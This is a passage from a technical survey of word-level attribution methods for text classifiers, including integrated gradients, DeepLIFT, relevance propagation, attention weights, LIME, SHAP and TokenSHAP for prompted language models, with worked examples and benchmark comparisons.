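The two classifiers give the same output for every subset of these words, yet integrated gradients gives "bad" a different sign in each. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that integrated gradients satisfies implementation invariance, meaning that networks with the same output for all inputs get the same scores. That guarantee doesn't cover these two networks, because "all inputs" includes the in-between vectors, where their outputs differ.

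Sundararajan and colleagues raise a similar objection to Shapley values. They suspect that the method produces artefacts because it combines parts of the input with parts of the baseline in ways the model never saw in training. Both Shapley values and integrated gradients run the model on inputs unlike its training data, the first using texts with gaps and the second using words at partial strength. Texts with gaps are easier to inspect, since a person can still read "not, fun". Sarpong and Commey describe integration paths that adapt to the model to avoid flat regions. These paths preserve completeness but may treat interchangeable inputs unequally.

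### Averaged vectors and omitted words

Gradients can pass through a text model that averages its word vectors into one sentence vector, because a mean is differentiable. If v is the average of n word vectors, moving one of them by a small amount moves v by 1/n of that amount, so backpropagation passes 1/n of the gradient at v to each word. Bodria and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that gradient methods work poorly on many text models because a "mean operation gradient does not exist". They also use gradient times input as a point of comparison for text, and they call integrated gradients immune to the problem, although it needs the same derivatives.

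If a classifier sees only the average of the word embeddings, every word gets the same gradient, so both norms give all the words the same score and highlight them all in the same colour. Gradient times input still distinguishes the words, because it multiplies the shared gradient by each word's embedding. If the classifier is also linear in the average, with no constant term, these scores add up exactly to the logit.

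The second statement is that integrated gradients computes a word's score "as a difference from the sentence without it". That describes leave-one-out, which gives "bad" +2 where integrated gradients gives −0.5. Integrated gradients compares the text with a baseline in which all the words are missing, and it never removes one word while the others stay at full strength. The statement would be true if a program ran integrated gradients once for each word, with a baseline that differed from the text only in that word. By completeness, each score would then equal the leave-one-out score, but it would take many gradient computations where leave-one-out needs one query.

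### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT needs one forward pass for the text, one for a reference input and one backward pass. Like integrated gradients, it explains the difference between the two outputs, but it takes that difference in one large step at every unit of the network. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) compares its basic quantity, the multiplier, to a derivative over a finite difference. The calculation has four steps:

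1. Record the output of every unit for the text and for the reference.
2. For a weighted sum, use the weights as multipliers. For a ReLU or a similar function, divide the change in its output by the change in its input (the Rescale rule).
3. Multiply the multipliers along each route from a word to the target score, and add up the routes.
4. Multiply the total by the change in the word itself.

Suppose a network detects "not bad" with a unit h = ReLU(n + b − 1) and computes z = −n − 3b + 5h + 2f. From an empty text to the full one, the input of the ReLU rises by 2 (from −1 to 1) and its output by 1 (from 0 to 1), so the multiplier is 0.5. "Bad" scores −3 + 5 × 0.5 = −0.5, "not" scores −1 + 2.5 = +1.5, and "fun" scores +2. The same steps give +2 each for "great, superb", where the gradient was 0.

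DeepLIFT also behaves better near a threshold. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) gives the example of a unit that outputs 0 until its input exceeds 10. When the input is 10 + ε, just above that point, the output is only ε, but gradient times input assigns 10 + ε to the input and −10 to the unit's constant term. DeepLIFT assigns ε to the input and 0 to the constant term.

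A second rule, RevealCancel, uses a two-player Shapley calculation to handle positive and negative influences that cancel inside a unit. As *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) explains, it measures the effect of the positive part before and after adding the negative part, and averages the two.

DeepLIFT's weakness is that its scores can depend on how a network arranges its calculation. The expressions

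ReLU(ReLU(a) − 1 − ReLU(b)) and ReLU(ReLU(a − 1) − ReLU(b))

are equal for all values of a and b. For a = 3 and b = 1 both return 1, but with a reference of 0 the Rescale rule gives scores of +1.5 and −0.5 for the first and +2 and −1 for the second. Sundararajan and colleagues are therefore right that DeepLIFT lacks implementation invariance, although Sarpong and Commey's overview credits the Rescale rule with it. Integrated gradients gives +1.5 and −0.5 for both.

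### Relevance propagation and its transformer versions

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the logit itself and passes it back through the layers. Each unit divides the relevance it receives among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed on the forward pass. Arras and colleagues write the standard rule for a weighted sum z_j = Σ z_i w_ij + b_j, where b_j is a constant, as

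R_i = Σ_j [z_i w_ij / (z_j + ε·sign(z_j))] · R_j.

The small ε prevents division by numbers close to zero. An activation function such as the ReLU passes its relevance on unchanged.

In the network with the unit h, the logit of 3 divides into −1 for "not", −3 for "bad", +5 for h and +2 for "fun". The 5 for h is then divided in proportion to the terms of its input, 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so "not" and "bad" get 5 each and the constant gets −5. The words' totals are +4, +2 and +2, the same as gradient times input. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) shows that the two methods always match when all the activation functions consist of straight pieces. The words' scores add up to 8 instead of 3 because they leave out the constant's −5. Arras and colleagues note that the token scores add up to the logit only if the network has no such constants.

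Transformers, the networks behind BERT and most current language models, also multiply quantities together. In an attention layer, each position computes a weight for every token, multiplies each token's value vector by its weight, and adds up the results. Because the weights also depend on the text, a rule is needed to divide the relevance between weights and values. CP-LRP, a 2022 version of LRP, treats the weights as constants and assigns all the relevance to the values. AttnLRP, from 2024, assigns half to each.

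If a network computes the interaction in the small classifier as the product 5nb, with "not" in the role of the weight and "bad" in the role of the value, the rules give these scores:

| Network and rule | not | bad | fun | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold unit h, standard rule | +4.0 | +2.0 | +2.0 | −5.0 |
| Product, weight treated as constant | −1.0 | +2.0 | +2.0 | 0 |
| Product, relevance halved | +1.5 | −0.5 | +2.0 | 0 |

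When a product's score is halved between its two factors, the scores for a product of three factors depend on the order of multiplication. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network computes (2 × 3) × 4, the 4 gets 12 and the other two factors get 6 each. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), the 2 gets 12 and the others get 6 each. In either case, setting any factor to zero removes the whole 24. The paper also compares two simplified attention networks for handwritten digits that shared their weights and differed only in the order of multiplication. The AttnLRP scores of the two networks had a correlation of 0.79, whereas their integrated gradients scores agreed perfectly.

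AttnLRP must also carry the relevance of the attention weights back through the softmax that produced them. It uses gradient times input for this step, which Arras and colleagues point out does not preserve total relevance. A softmax whose inputs are all 0 still returns equal positive weights, so part of its output cannot be attributed to any input. You and colleagues suspect that this step makes AttnLRP agree less with leave-one-out. On short film reviews, its scores for BERT had an average correlation of 0.22 with leave-one-out, compared with 0.52 for CP-LRP. On longer reviews the correlations were almost equal, at 0.25 for AttnLRP and 0.26 for CP-LRP. A low correlation is not necessarily a fault, since leave-one-out can miss important words. In "great, superb", for example, removing either word may change the prediction little because the other remains.

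A programmer can get both versions from ordinary backpropagation. Arras and colleagues replace a product ab with 0.5ab + 0.5ab and have the software treat the second half as a constant. The output does not change, but the gradient with respect to each factor is halved, and multiplying it by the factor gives exactly the relevance that AttnLRP assigns. For BERT, this was nearly twice as fast as a toolbox that calculates relevance explicitly. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) instead propagates relevance through the graph of elementary operations that the software records for backpropagation, and normally handles an operation once all the relevance due to it has arrived.

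### Attention weights as scores

A transformer already computes an attention weight for every token, and these weights can be displayed as highlights without a backward pass or a baseline. Because they come from a softmax, they are all positive and add up to one, so they cannot show that a word counts against the class. They are also the same whichever class the user asks about.

A large attention weight does not guarantee an effect. If a comma has a weight of 0.7 and a value vector of zeros, while "fun" has a weight of 0.3 and a value of 2, the layer's output is 0.6, all from "fun". Standard BERT also has 12 layers with 12 sets of weights each, so anyone using the weights as scores has to choose among 144 sets or combine them. Attention rollout averages each layer's weight matrix with the identity matrix, which represents the part of each token that passes through unchanged, and multiplies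 the results across layers. You et al. object that this still leaves out the value vectors and the non-attention layers. They also cite earlier work in which transformers performed surprisingly well with fixed attention patterns that did not depend on the text.

The dispute over attention as explanation began with recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and then use attention to combine the results. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace compared the learned weights with gradient-based scores and, as Bodria and colleagues report, often found no correlation. They also shuffled the weights and searched for very different ones that left the prediction almost unchanged, which they often found. This can happen if, for example, the network's vectors for "great" and "superb" are identical, because weights of 0.9 and 0.1 then give the same output as 0.1 and 0.9.

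Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). They objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the attention weights separately for each text, whereas a real network must produce all its weights with one set of parameters. They first replaced the learned weights with equal ones and found that accuracy barely fell on some datasets, so those datasets cannot test whether attention explains predictions. They then trained whole networks to imitate the original predictions with different attention weights. Finally, they supplied the weights to a simpler network that looks at each word in isolation. The original weights helped this network more than the imitators' weights did, so the original weights contained information about which words mattered for the task.

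The two sets of experiments are compatible. Learned attention weights can be informative even if other weights fit the same prediction, and according to Sarpong and Commey, Wiegreffe and Pinter treat attention as one plausible explanation among several. However, their reply does not solve the larger problem for sentence highlighting, which is that even informative weights have no sign. Bodria and colleagues recommend other kinds of explanation for text.

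Some methods use attention together with other signals. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) describes TransAtt, which propagates relevance through all the layers, combines it with the gradients of the attention weights and merges the layers by rollout. The gradients make the result specific to a particular class, which the attention weights alone cannot do.

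## How word highlights differ from image maps and tabular scores

Most of the methods in the last three sections also work on images and tables. Bodria and colleagues define the three kinds of explanation almost identically. Feature importance gives a signed number for each column of a table row, sentence highlighting gives one for each word of a text, and a saliency map gives one for each pixel of an image. (In computer vision, "saliency map" can also mean a prediction of where people will look.) The formulas carry over from one kind of data to another, but the scores don't mean quite the same thing in each.

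### Units and their absence

In a table, every record has the same named columns, so an explanation can score each column. Text is already divided into words, but someone still has to choose whether to score tokens, words or phrases. A single pixel in an image means little, so many image methods score superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colour or brightness.

An algorithm draws these patches, and the explanation depends on which algorithm is used. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (Schallner, Rabold and colleagues, 2019) compared four such algorithms on biological images. The regions that LIME marked as relevant varied strongly between algorithms, and those from Quickshift, LIME's default, agreed least with the regions in a human reference. Agreement with a person measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, but the variation is a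 problem for both. *LIMEcraft* (2021) reports that LIME's superpixels favour sharp boundaries and go wrong when an image is noisy, when one object partly covers another, or when the object has a pattern such as zebra stripes. It lets the user draw the patches by hand instead. On very small images, Bodria and colleagues found that LIME sometimes treated the whole picture as one superpixel, so there were no separate patches to compare.

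*What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) calculates how superpixel boundaries affect the scores for a simple detector, which returns 1 if all the pixels in a given shape are bright and 0 otherwise. If the shape lies inside one superpixel, that superpixel scores 1. If it extends over p superpixels, each scores about 1/2^(p−1) when the bandwidth is wide and the missing superpixels are black. The score therefore halves even if only a sliver of the shape crosses into a second superpixel. With five superpixels, each would score about 0.0625, for a total of 0.31.

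Absence also works differently. A program can delete a word and close the gap, but an image classifier needs a full grid of pixels and a tabular classifier needs a value in every column. Images and tables therefore always require a replacement. For images, it may be grey, black, a blur or the average colour of the region. Each of these fails when it resembles the part it replaces. LIME's default is the average colour of the superpixel, and a cloudless sky filled with its average blue is still a sky. It would score near zero even if the classifier relied on it. Garreau and Mardaoui show this exactly for a linear model, where a superpixel's score is

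Σ λ_u(x_u − x̄_u).

The sum runs over the pixels u in the superpixel. λ_u is the model's weight for pixel u, x_u is the pixel's value, and x̄_u is the value that replaces it. If a pixel's two values are equal, its weight makes no difference.

Unnatural inputs are as much a concern for images as for text. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) argues that LIME's greyed-out patches look unrealistic, and fills them with generated content instead. This is similar to using a language model to choose substitute words in text.

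In a table, a removed value is usually replaced with the column's mean or a value sampled from other records. The mean of a yes/no column might be 0.4, which no record contains. Sampled values do occur in the data, but they can form impossible combinations, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience. SHAP's tabular explanations usually start from the model's average output. In a census example from Bodria and colleagues, the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. Its average output was 0.18 and its output for one person was 0.79, so that person's scores had to add up to 0.61. These scores explain how the person differs from the average person, whereas SHAP's text scores normally explain how a text differs from a fully masked one.

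### Order, position and values in between

The order of columns in a table carries no meaning, so rearranging them and adjusting the model to match leaves every prediction the same. Word order affects meaning, as "not bad, fun" and "bad, not fun" show, and deleting a word moves all the later words forward. Pixels have fixed positions, but the same pixel may show sky in one photograph and a dog in the next.

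Integrated gradients also suits images better than text, because a half-faded pixel is still a pixel, while a half-strength word vector doesn't correspond to any word. For image models whose output changes smoothly, Garreau and Mardaoui show that LIME's score for a superpixel resembles the sum of the integrated gradients inside it. They measured the overlap between the two methods' five highest-scoring superpixels as the number in both lists divided by the number in either. The overlap was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer on tiny images and 0.35 for the large InceptionV3 network on ordinary photographs, compared with about 0.05 for random choice.

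A numerical column such as age has values in between too, but many tabular classifiers cannot use them. The output of a random forest, for example, is flat except for sudden steps. Garreau and Mardaoui point out that the gradient of such a model is zero, so integrated gradients gives every feature a score of zero.

### Three versions of LIME

LIME fits a linear model to altered copies in all three cases, but almost every other step differs.

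| Step | Images | Texts | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Superpixel | Distinct word | Column, with numbers sorted into bins |
| Making a copy | Replace each superpixel with probability one half | Draw a number of words, then delete that many | Draw a bin for each column, then a value inside it |
| Unit counts as present | The patch is unchanged | The word is still there | The new value is in the record's own bin |
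| Distance from the original | Cosine | Cosine | Euclidean |
| Usual display | The five highest positive patches | The largest scores of either sign | A signed bar for each column's bin |

When LIME makes altered copies of an image with 100 superpixels, about 96 per cent of the copies lose between 40 and 60 of them, and practically none lose fewer than ten. In a text with 100 distinct words, a copy is as likely to lose one word as fifty. LIME's image explanations therefore describe how the classifier treats images with about half their superpixels removed, while its text explanations also reflect how it treats lightly edited texts.

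If "not", "bad" and "fun" were three superpixels, the image version would make all eight subsets equally likely. At the default bandwidth, "bad" would then score +0.85, compared with −0.07 in the text version.

For tables, LIME divides each numerical column into bins. Garreau and von Luxburg describe the default, which uses quartiles, so each bin holds a quarter of the training data. A typical copy therefore falls in a different bin from the record in about three quarters of these columns. *Explainability Fact Sheets* describes these copies as more of a global sample than a local one. LIME partly compensates by giving more weight to copies close to the record.

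Binning also changes what a score means. Suppose a model's output rises steadily with income and averages 1, 2, 3 and 4 in the four quarters. For a person in the second quarter, LIME compares 2 with the average of the other three, which is 2.67, and returns −0.67. For a person in the third quarter, it returns +0.67. More income would raise the output for both people, so the sign shows only how each person's income compares with other incomes. Garreau and von Luxburg note that the bins break the obvious link between LIME and the gradient. Among other packages, localModel draws its bins separately for each record and iml uses none, according to *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), a later paper by the same two researchers.

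### Where the theory for text and tables diverges

Mardaoui and Garreau compare their formula for text with the one for tables. In both, a unit's score depends on the weighted average output over all copies and over the copies that contain the unit. The text formula also has a term for the copies that contain each of the other words.

The additional term is necessary because the words in a copy are not independent. LIME for text first draws how many words to delete, so whether one word survives depends on whether the others do. The cosine distance also makes the words dependent, since it is based on the share of missing words. For a table, LIME draws each column separately, and the squared Euclidean distance is the number of columns that have changed bins, so a copy's weight is a product of one factor per column. In the small classifier, "fun" got +1.12 as a word at the default bandwidth.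 If the three words were independent yes/no columns, it would get exactly +2 at any bandwidth, ignoring the ridge penalty and sampling error.

Images fall between text and tabular data. Their superpixels change independently, but the cosine distance still connects them. Garreau and Mardaoui show that the additional term disappears as the bandwidth grows.

Text has the further complication that deleting a word changes the normalised TF-IDF values of the remaining words, whereas replacing one column of a table leaves the others unchanged. However, the theory for text needs no bins, unlike the theory for tabular data. The theory for images guarantees stable scores with fewer copies than the theory for text does, but Garreau and Mardaoui attribute this to the way the proof works and do not recommend sampling less.

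### What the sign refers to

Many image maps have no negative values. Some show only the size of the gradient. LIME's usual display highlights the five superpixels with the highest positive scores, although the software can also show negative ones in another colour. Grad-CAM++, a method that weights the feature maps inside an image network, uses only positive gradients to compute its weights. An unmarked region in such a map may be irrelevant or evidence against the class.

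Dropping the sign makes some sense for single pixels. The sign of a pixel's gradient shows whether making the pixel brighter would raise the score. If a classifier recognises cats by their contrast with the background, brighter fur raises the score for a white cat on a dark sofa, and darker fur raises it for a black cat on a white sofa. The fur would have opposite signs in the two pictures, though it is evidence for "cat" in both. The sign of a superpixel is easier to interpret, because it shows whether covering that part of the picture raises or lowers the score.

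Readers can confuse a word's meaning with its score. Pixels don't cause this confusion because a pixel has no meaning of its own. In the earlier example, "best" and "shame" both had negative scores despite their opposite connotations.

In a tabular explanation, the sign of a column's score applies only to that column's value in the record being explained. Bodria and colleagues invent a loan application that a model denies, with scores of 0.8 for age, 0 for income and −0.2 for education. The 0.8 means that this applicant's age counted towards denial. A reader who doesn't know whether the applicant is 19 or 70 can't tell which ages the model treats unfavourably, so tabular displays need to show the value next to the score. In a house-price prediction example from *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, the green bar applies to a low value in the "lower status population" column, not to the column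 as a whole.

Explanation methods can also disagree when the features are named columns. When Bodria and colleagues explained two predictions on the census data, the column for sex counted in favour under Shapley values but against in a break-down plot, which adds the columns in a single order.

### Averaging scores over a dataset

Every record in a table has one value for age, so a thousand explanations contain a thousand scores for age. Averaging them gives a global measure of the column's importance. Analysts usually average the absolute values because positive and negative scores cancel. If the model is linear and each score is computed by replacing the value with the column's mean, the score is the column's weight times the value's difference from the mean. The signed scores therefore average zero for every column, however important it is.

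Word scores are harder to average across texts, because a word is missing from most texts and may occur several times in others, with a different score each time. In the small classifier, leave-one-out gives "bad" a score of +2 in "not bad, fun" and −3 in "bad, fun". The signed average is −0.5, which makes the word look unimportant even though the average absolute score is 2.5.

Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), in *Behind the [MASK]*, report both averages for a classifier that detects dementia from transcripts of people describing a picture. They trained it with five random seeds and used integrated gradients to explain its probability of dementia on 48 test transcripts. For a word w that occurs N times, with scores a_1 to a_N, the two averages are

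mean signed score = (a_1 + … + a_N)/N

mean absolute score = (|a_1| + … + |a_N|)/N.

Together, the mean absolute score and the mean signed score show how consistently a word's scores point in one direction. Half the difference between the mean absolute score and the size of the mean signed score is the part of the mean absolute score that comes from scores opposing the word's average direction. The last column of the table gives this part as a percentage of the mean absolute score.

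| Word | Occurrences over five seeds | Mean signed | Mean absolute | Pointing the other way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reach | 55 | +0.254 | 0.337 | 12% |
| cookies | 150 | +0.113 | 0.298 | 31% |
| okay | 60 | −0.518 | 0.578 | 5% |
| lid | 40 | −0.140 | 0.146 | 2% |
| uh | 635 | −0.078 | 0.117 | 17% |

"Lid" almost always counted against dementia, while "cookies" often counted for it and often against it. Across the 163 words analyzed, the signed averages had a mean of −0.0015 and the absolute averages a mean of 0.072. Anyone who looked only at the signed averages would conclude that most words hardly mattered.

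These averages depend on several rules that a table does not need. The first rule is which tokens to count as the same word. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde convert tokens to lower case and remove the markers of word fragments, but they count different forms of a word separately. In a second analysis, which used SHAP on one seed, "reach" averaged +0.0278 over 11 occurrences and "reaching" averaged −0.0132 over 19. Merging the two forms would give +0.002 and make the word appear irrelevant.

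Another rule, from Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde, requires a word to occur at least ten times over the five seeds and to appear in an average of at least five transcripts per seed. The first requirement is redundant, because any word that meets the second occurs at least 25 times over five seeds. "Quiet" just qualifies with 25, but these are the same five occurrences scored by five versions of the model. Extra seeds show how much the scores depend on training, but they don't add new speakers.

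A word's average score also depends on whether each occurrence or each text counts equally. Suppose a word scores +0.6 once in one text and −0.2 three times in another. The average over occurrences is 0. Averaging within each text first gives +0.6 and −0.2, which average to +0.2. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde average over occurrences, so a speaker who says "uh" many times has more influence on the word's score than one who says it once.

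Even carefully averaged word scores are not facts about language. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde warn against reading the negative score of "uh" as evidence against dementia, since such fillers can accompany cognitive impairment. Many of the highest-scoring words just describe the picture. Of the 20 words at the top and bottom of their ranking, only 11 had the same sign under SHAP, about as many as expected by chance. "Cookies" was among those that changed sign.

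### The survey's image benchmark

Image methods can highlight different parts of the same image, just as word methods can highlight different words in the same text. Bodria and colleagues applied several methods to a photograph of an ice hockey match from the class "puck". LIME highlighted the ice, Grad-CAM++ the player's stick, Grad-CAM the fans, and RISE the player.

Bodria and colleagues compared the methods numerically on 100 random images from each of three datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour images in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs). The deletion test turns pixels black in order of importance and measures how the classifier's accuracy falls. The insertion test starts from a blurred image and restores the most important pixels first. Each score is the area under the accuracy curve, so a good explanation has a low deletion score and a high insertion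 score. The paper describes the order of deletion as "increasing" importance, but a low score is good only if the most important pixels are deleted first.

Four of the methods in the table are mainly for images. Grad-CAM uses gradients to weight the feature maps in the last convolutional layer and enlarges the coarse result, and Grad-CAM++ refines those weights. XRAI adds up integrated gradients over regions of the image. RISE covers the image with many random masks and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that leave the classifier's score high.

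| Method | MNIST insertion | MNIST deletion | CIFAR-10 insertion | CIFAR-10 deletion | ImageNet insertion | ImageNet deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.807 | 0.388 | 0.41 | 0.221 | 0.34 | 0.051 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.976 | 0.120 | 0.56 | 0.127 | 0.28 | 0.014 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.975 | 0.128 | 0.64 | 0.118 | 0.37 | 0.019 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.976 | 0.120 | 0.57 | 0.127 | 0.28 | 0.014 |
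| SmoothGrad | 0.959 | 0.135 | 0.55 | 0.153 | 0.34 | 0.033 |
| XRAI | 0.956 | 0.151 | 0.58 | 0.144 | 0.40 | 0.086 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.941 | 0.297 | 0.57 | 0.153 | 0.21 | 0.139 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.941 | 0.252 | 0.52 | 0.283 | 0.32 | 0.081 |
| RISE | 0.978 | 0.120 | 0.61 | 0.124 | 0.50 | 0.044 |

Bodria and colleagues rank RISE first overall, followed by integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and relevance propagation. They suspect that changing one pixel at a time favours methods that score single pixels. The insertion and deletion tests also rank methods differently. On ImageNet, XRAI ranks second best on insertion and second worst on deletion. Small differences mean little, because the ImageNet insertion scores have standard deviations of about 0.2 to 0.26 between images. With 100 images, the uncertainty of each average is about 0.02, so the benchmark can't reliably distinguish LIME's 0.34 from the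 0.37 of integrated gradients.

Some scores also changed between versions of the survey. In the 2021 preprint, Bodria and colleagues gave integrated gradients an insertion score of 0.50 on CIFAR-10, the second-lowest of the nine methods. The published version gives it 0.64, the highest. The preprint also ranked SmoothGrad first on MNIST insertion with 0.979, but the published version gives it 0.959. The other seven methods have the same scores in both versions.

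None of these scores can be compared with the survey's scores for text. The deletion test removes words from a text, but it blacks out pixels in an image. The insertion test starts from an empty text, but for images it starts from a blurred photograph, which still shows colours and rough shapes. The steps also differ in size, since one word is 5 per cent of a 20-word review, while one pixel is a tiny fraction of a photograph.

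The number of classes matters even more. With ten equally common digits, a classifier that gives the same answer for every fully blacked-out image is right about 10 per cent of the time, so the best MNIST deletion score of 0.120 is close to the minimum. With two equally common sentiment classes, a classifier that always gives the same answer is right half the time. A deletion score of 0.6 for a text and 0.014 for a photograph therefore does not show that the photograph has the better explanation. The scores can only rank methods within a single column, since even the image datasets differ in their classes and the ImageNet classifier is a different network.

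## Highlights when the classifier is a prompted language model

Instead of training a classifier, a developer can prompt a general language model to name the class, for example with "Is this review positive or negative? Answer with one word. Review: not bad, fun". The model outputs text rather than a number for each class. This text can differ from run to run because the model normally samples each token from a probability distribution. A company that hosts the model may return only the text, without gradients or probabilities.

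The prompt contains the review, an instruction, and often a few labelled examples. To explain the verdict on the review, it makes sense to score only the review's words and keep the rest fixed. If a method also removed "positive or negative" from the instruction, the model might summarise the review and never give a label. The classifier is the model together with the fixed parts of the prompt, so a different instruction can produce a different highlight for the same review.

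A developer who wants to improve the prompt needs scores for its instructions, and single tokens are poor units for that. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) scores whole parts of prompts that ask for program code, such as the task description or a rule about upper and lower case. If a rule scores near zero, the model either ignored it or would have followed it anyway.

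### Where the target score comes from

If the model's probabilities are available, a program can compute the target score from those of the label tokens. Suppose the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.60 as the next token and "negative" 0.03, with the other 0.37 spread over openings such as "The". The logarithm of the ratio, ln(0.60/0.03) ≈ 3.0, serves as the logit. The ratio leaves out the 0.37, which is useful because deleting a word may change how the model begins its answer without changing the label it predicts. For a label of several tokens, the program multiplies the tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it.

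Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, score a prompt token by

A = ln[P(answer | full prompt) / P(answer | prompt with that token unknown)].

A positive score means the token made the answer more likely. "Unknown" means an average over every token in the vocabulary that could fill the position, weighted by how well each fits the rest of the prompt. Bayes' rule gives these weights from the model's probabilities. Shilpika and colleagues note that these probabilities are easy to obtain when a model runs locally rather than through a chatbot or a vendor's interface.

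Like other scores based on likely substitutes, this score understates the importance of predictable tokens. If a token has a 98 per cent probability given the rest of the prompt, its score cannot exceed ln(1/0.98), or about 0.02.

When the model's probabilities are unavailable, one option is to ask the same question many times and use the share of answers that give the label. Another is to ask the model for a probability, as AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) did in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* for events such as a company's bankruptcy. This gives a graded score from a single answer, but the number is generated text and may not match how often the model would choose that label.

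A third option is to measure how similar the answer to an altered prompt is to the original answer. This works for free text too, but the score also reflects differences in wording. With plain word counts, "The review is positive" has a cosine similarity of 0.75 with "The review is negative" but only 0.5 with "Positive", so the opposite verdict scores as more similar than the same verdict in fewer words. Requiring a one-word answer largely avoids this problem.

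### How many answers a word needs

Suppose a language model answers "positive" with the small classifier's probabilities, 0.953 for "not bad, fun" and 0.731 without "fun". The leave-one-out score for "fun" should then be 0.222. With one sampled answer per version, the measured score is 0 in 71 per cent of runs, +1 in 26 per cent and −1 in 3 per cent. With ten answers per version, the standard error is 0.155, and the score is still zero or less in about 13 per cent of runs.

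If p and p' are the probabilities with and without the word, the number of answers needed for each version is roughly

n = 7.85 · [p(1 − p) + p'(1 − p')] / (p − p')².

This gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the word's effect with a test at the 5 per cent level.

| Probability with the word | Probability without it | Effect | Answers per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.953 | 0.731 | 0.222 | 39 |
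| 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 683 |
| 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 3,839 |

Most words in a long review have small effects. To detect effects of 0.05 in a review of 100 words, leave-one-out would need about 69,000 answers. Even then, if no word had any effect, the test would pick out about five of the 100 by chance.

Every word's score depends on the answers to the full text. If the share of "positive" answers is 0.1 too high, every score rises by 0.1, which leaves the ranking unchanged but can change the signs of words with scores near zero. Converting the shares to logits is also a problem because all ten answers to "not bad, fun" are "positive" in 62 per cent of runs, which makes the logit infinite.

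Many models have a temperature setting that controls randomness, and at zero the model always picks the most likely token. This removes most of the noise, but the score then shows only whether the label changes. "Not" would score 1, and "fun" would score 0 because the model still answers "positive" without it.

### TokenSHAP

Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024), in *TokenSHAP*, combine the similarity between answers with the idea behind Shapley values. The method works as follows:

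1. It sends the full prompt to the model and keeps the answer.
2. It makes one copy of the prompt without each token, and adds a random sample of copies that lack several tokens.
3. It gets one answer for each copy and measures its similarity to the original answer, using the cosine between their TF-IDF values.
4. For each token, it takes the average similarity of the copies that contain the token and subtracts the average of those that do not.
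5. It normalises the results and displays them on a scale from blue to red.

TokenSHAP gives signed scores. A positive score means that the token's presence brings the answer closer to the original one. This amounts to support for the predicted class when the answer is a single label, but the sign does not refer to any class when the answer is a paragraph.

The sign can also depend on which copies the method uses. The table applies step 4 to "not bad, fun", for a model that always answers with the label to which the small classifier gives the higher probability. A copy's similarity is 1 if the model answers "positive" and 0 if it answers "negative".

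| Copies used | not | bad | fun |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three copies with one word missing | +1.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| All seven non-empty subsets | +0.42 | −0.17 | +0.42 |

"Fun" has a negative score in the upper row although it supports "positive" in every context. When each copy lacks exactly one token, the scores always add up to zero, so any token that matters less than average, such as a harmless comma, gets a negative score and looks like evidence against the answer. A programmer who follows the pseudocode in Horovicz and Goldshmidt's paper literally will get only these copies, because the pseudocode takes a minimum where it needs a maximum and so never adds the random copies.

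Even with every subset included, step 4 gives all of them equal weight, so the scores generally differ from Shapley values.

In one experiment, Horovicz and Goldshmidt inserted random words into prompts and checked whether the inserted words scored lower than the original words. The average difference was 0.033 for TokenSHAP and 0.017 for random scores. Random scores should show no difference on average, so chance alone produced a gap about half as large as TokenSHAP's. An inserted word may also change the answer, so a high score for it can be correct. Vitale and colleagues avoided this problem in a similar test by using only insertions that left the output unchanged.

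In another experiment, extra random copies improved accuracy only once the method used about 40 per cent of all possible combinations, which would be about 419,000 queries for a 20-token prompt.

### Comparing whole distributions of answers

TokenSHAP asks for one answer per copy, so it cannot tell a word's effect from random variation. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, designed distribution-based sensitivity analysis to solve this problem. For each word, the method does the following:

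1. It collects 40 answers to the original prompt at a temperature of 1.
2. It replaces the word with a close synonym, which GPT-4 suggests, and collects 40 answers to the new prompt.
3. It turns every answer into an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings lie close together.
4. It computes the energy distance, 2A − B − C. A is the average distance between an answer from one group and an answer from the other, while B and C are the average distances within each group.
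5. It shuffles the 80 answers into two random groups 500 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with an energy distance at least as large as the real one.
6. It repeats this for other synonyms and other occurrences of the word, and averages the distances and the p-values.

The score has no sign. If every answer is one of two labels, and different labels are a distance of 1 apart, the energy distance is 2(p − p')², where p and p' are the shares of "positive" before and after the swap. A swap that moves the share from 0.5 to 0.7 and one that moves it from 0.5 to 0.3 both score 0.08. For a classification task, a user could recover the direction by comparing the shares themselves. (The formula in the main text uses similarities where the code in the appendix uses distances. With similarities, the energy distance would come out negative, so the code is the version to follow.)

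Words with no effect usually score above zero, because two samples of 40 answers usually differ by chance. When the true share is 0.5, an irrelevant word scores 0.025 on average, the same score that a real change of 11 percentage points would produce without noise. The p-value is therefore essential, although an average of several p-values is not itself an ordinary p-value.

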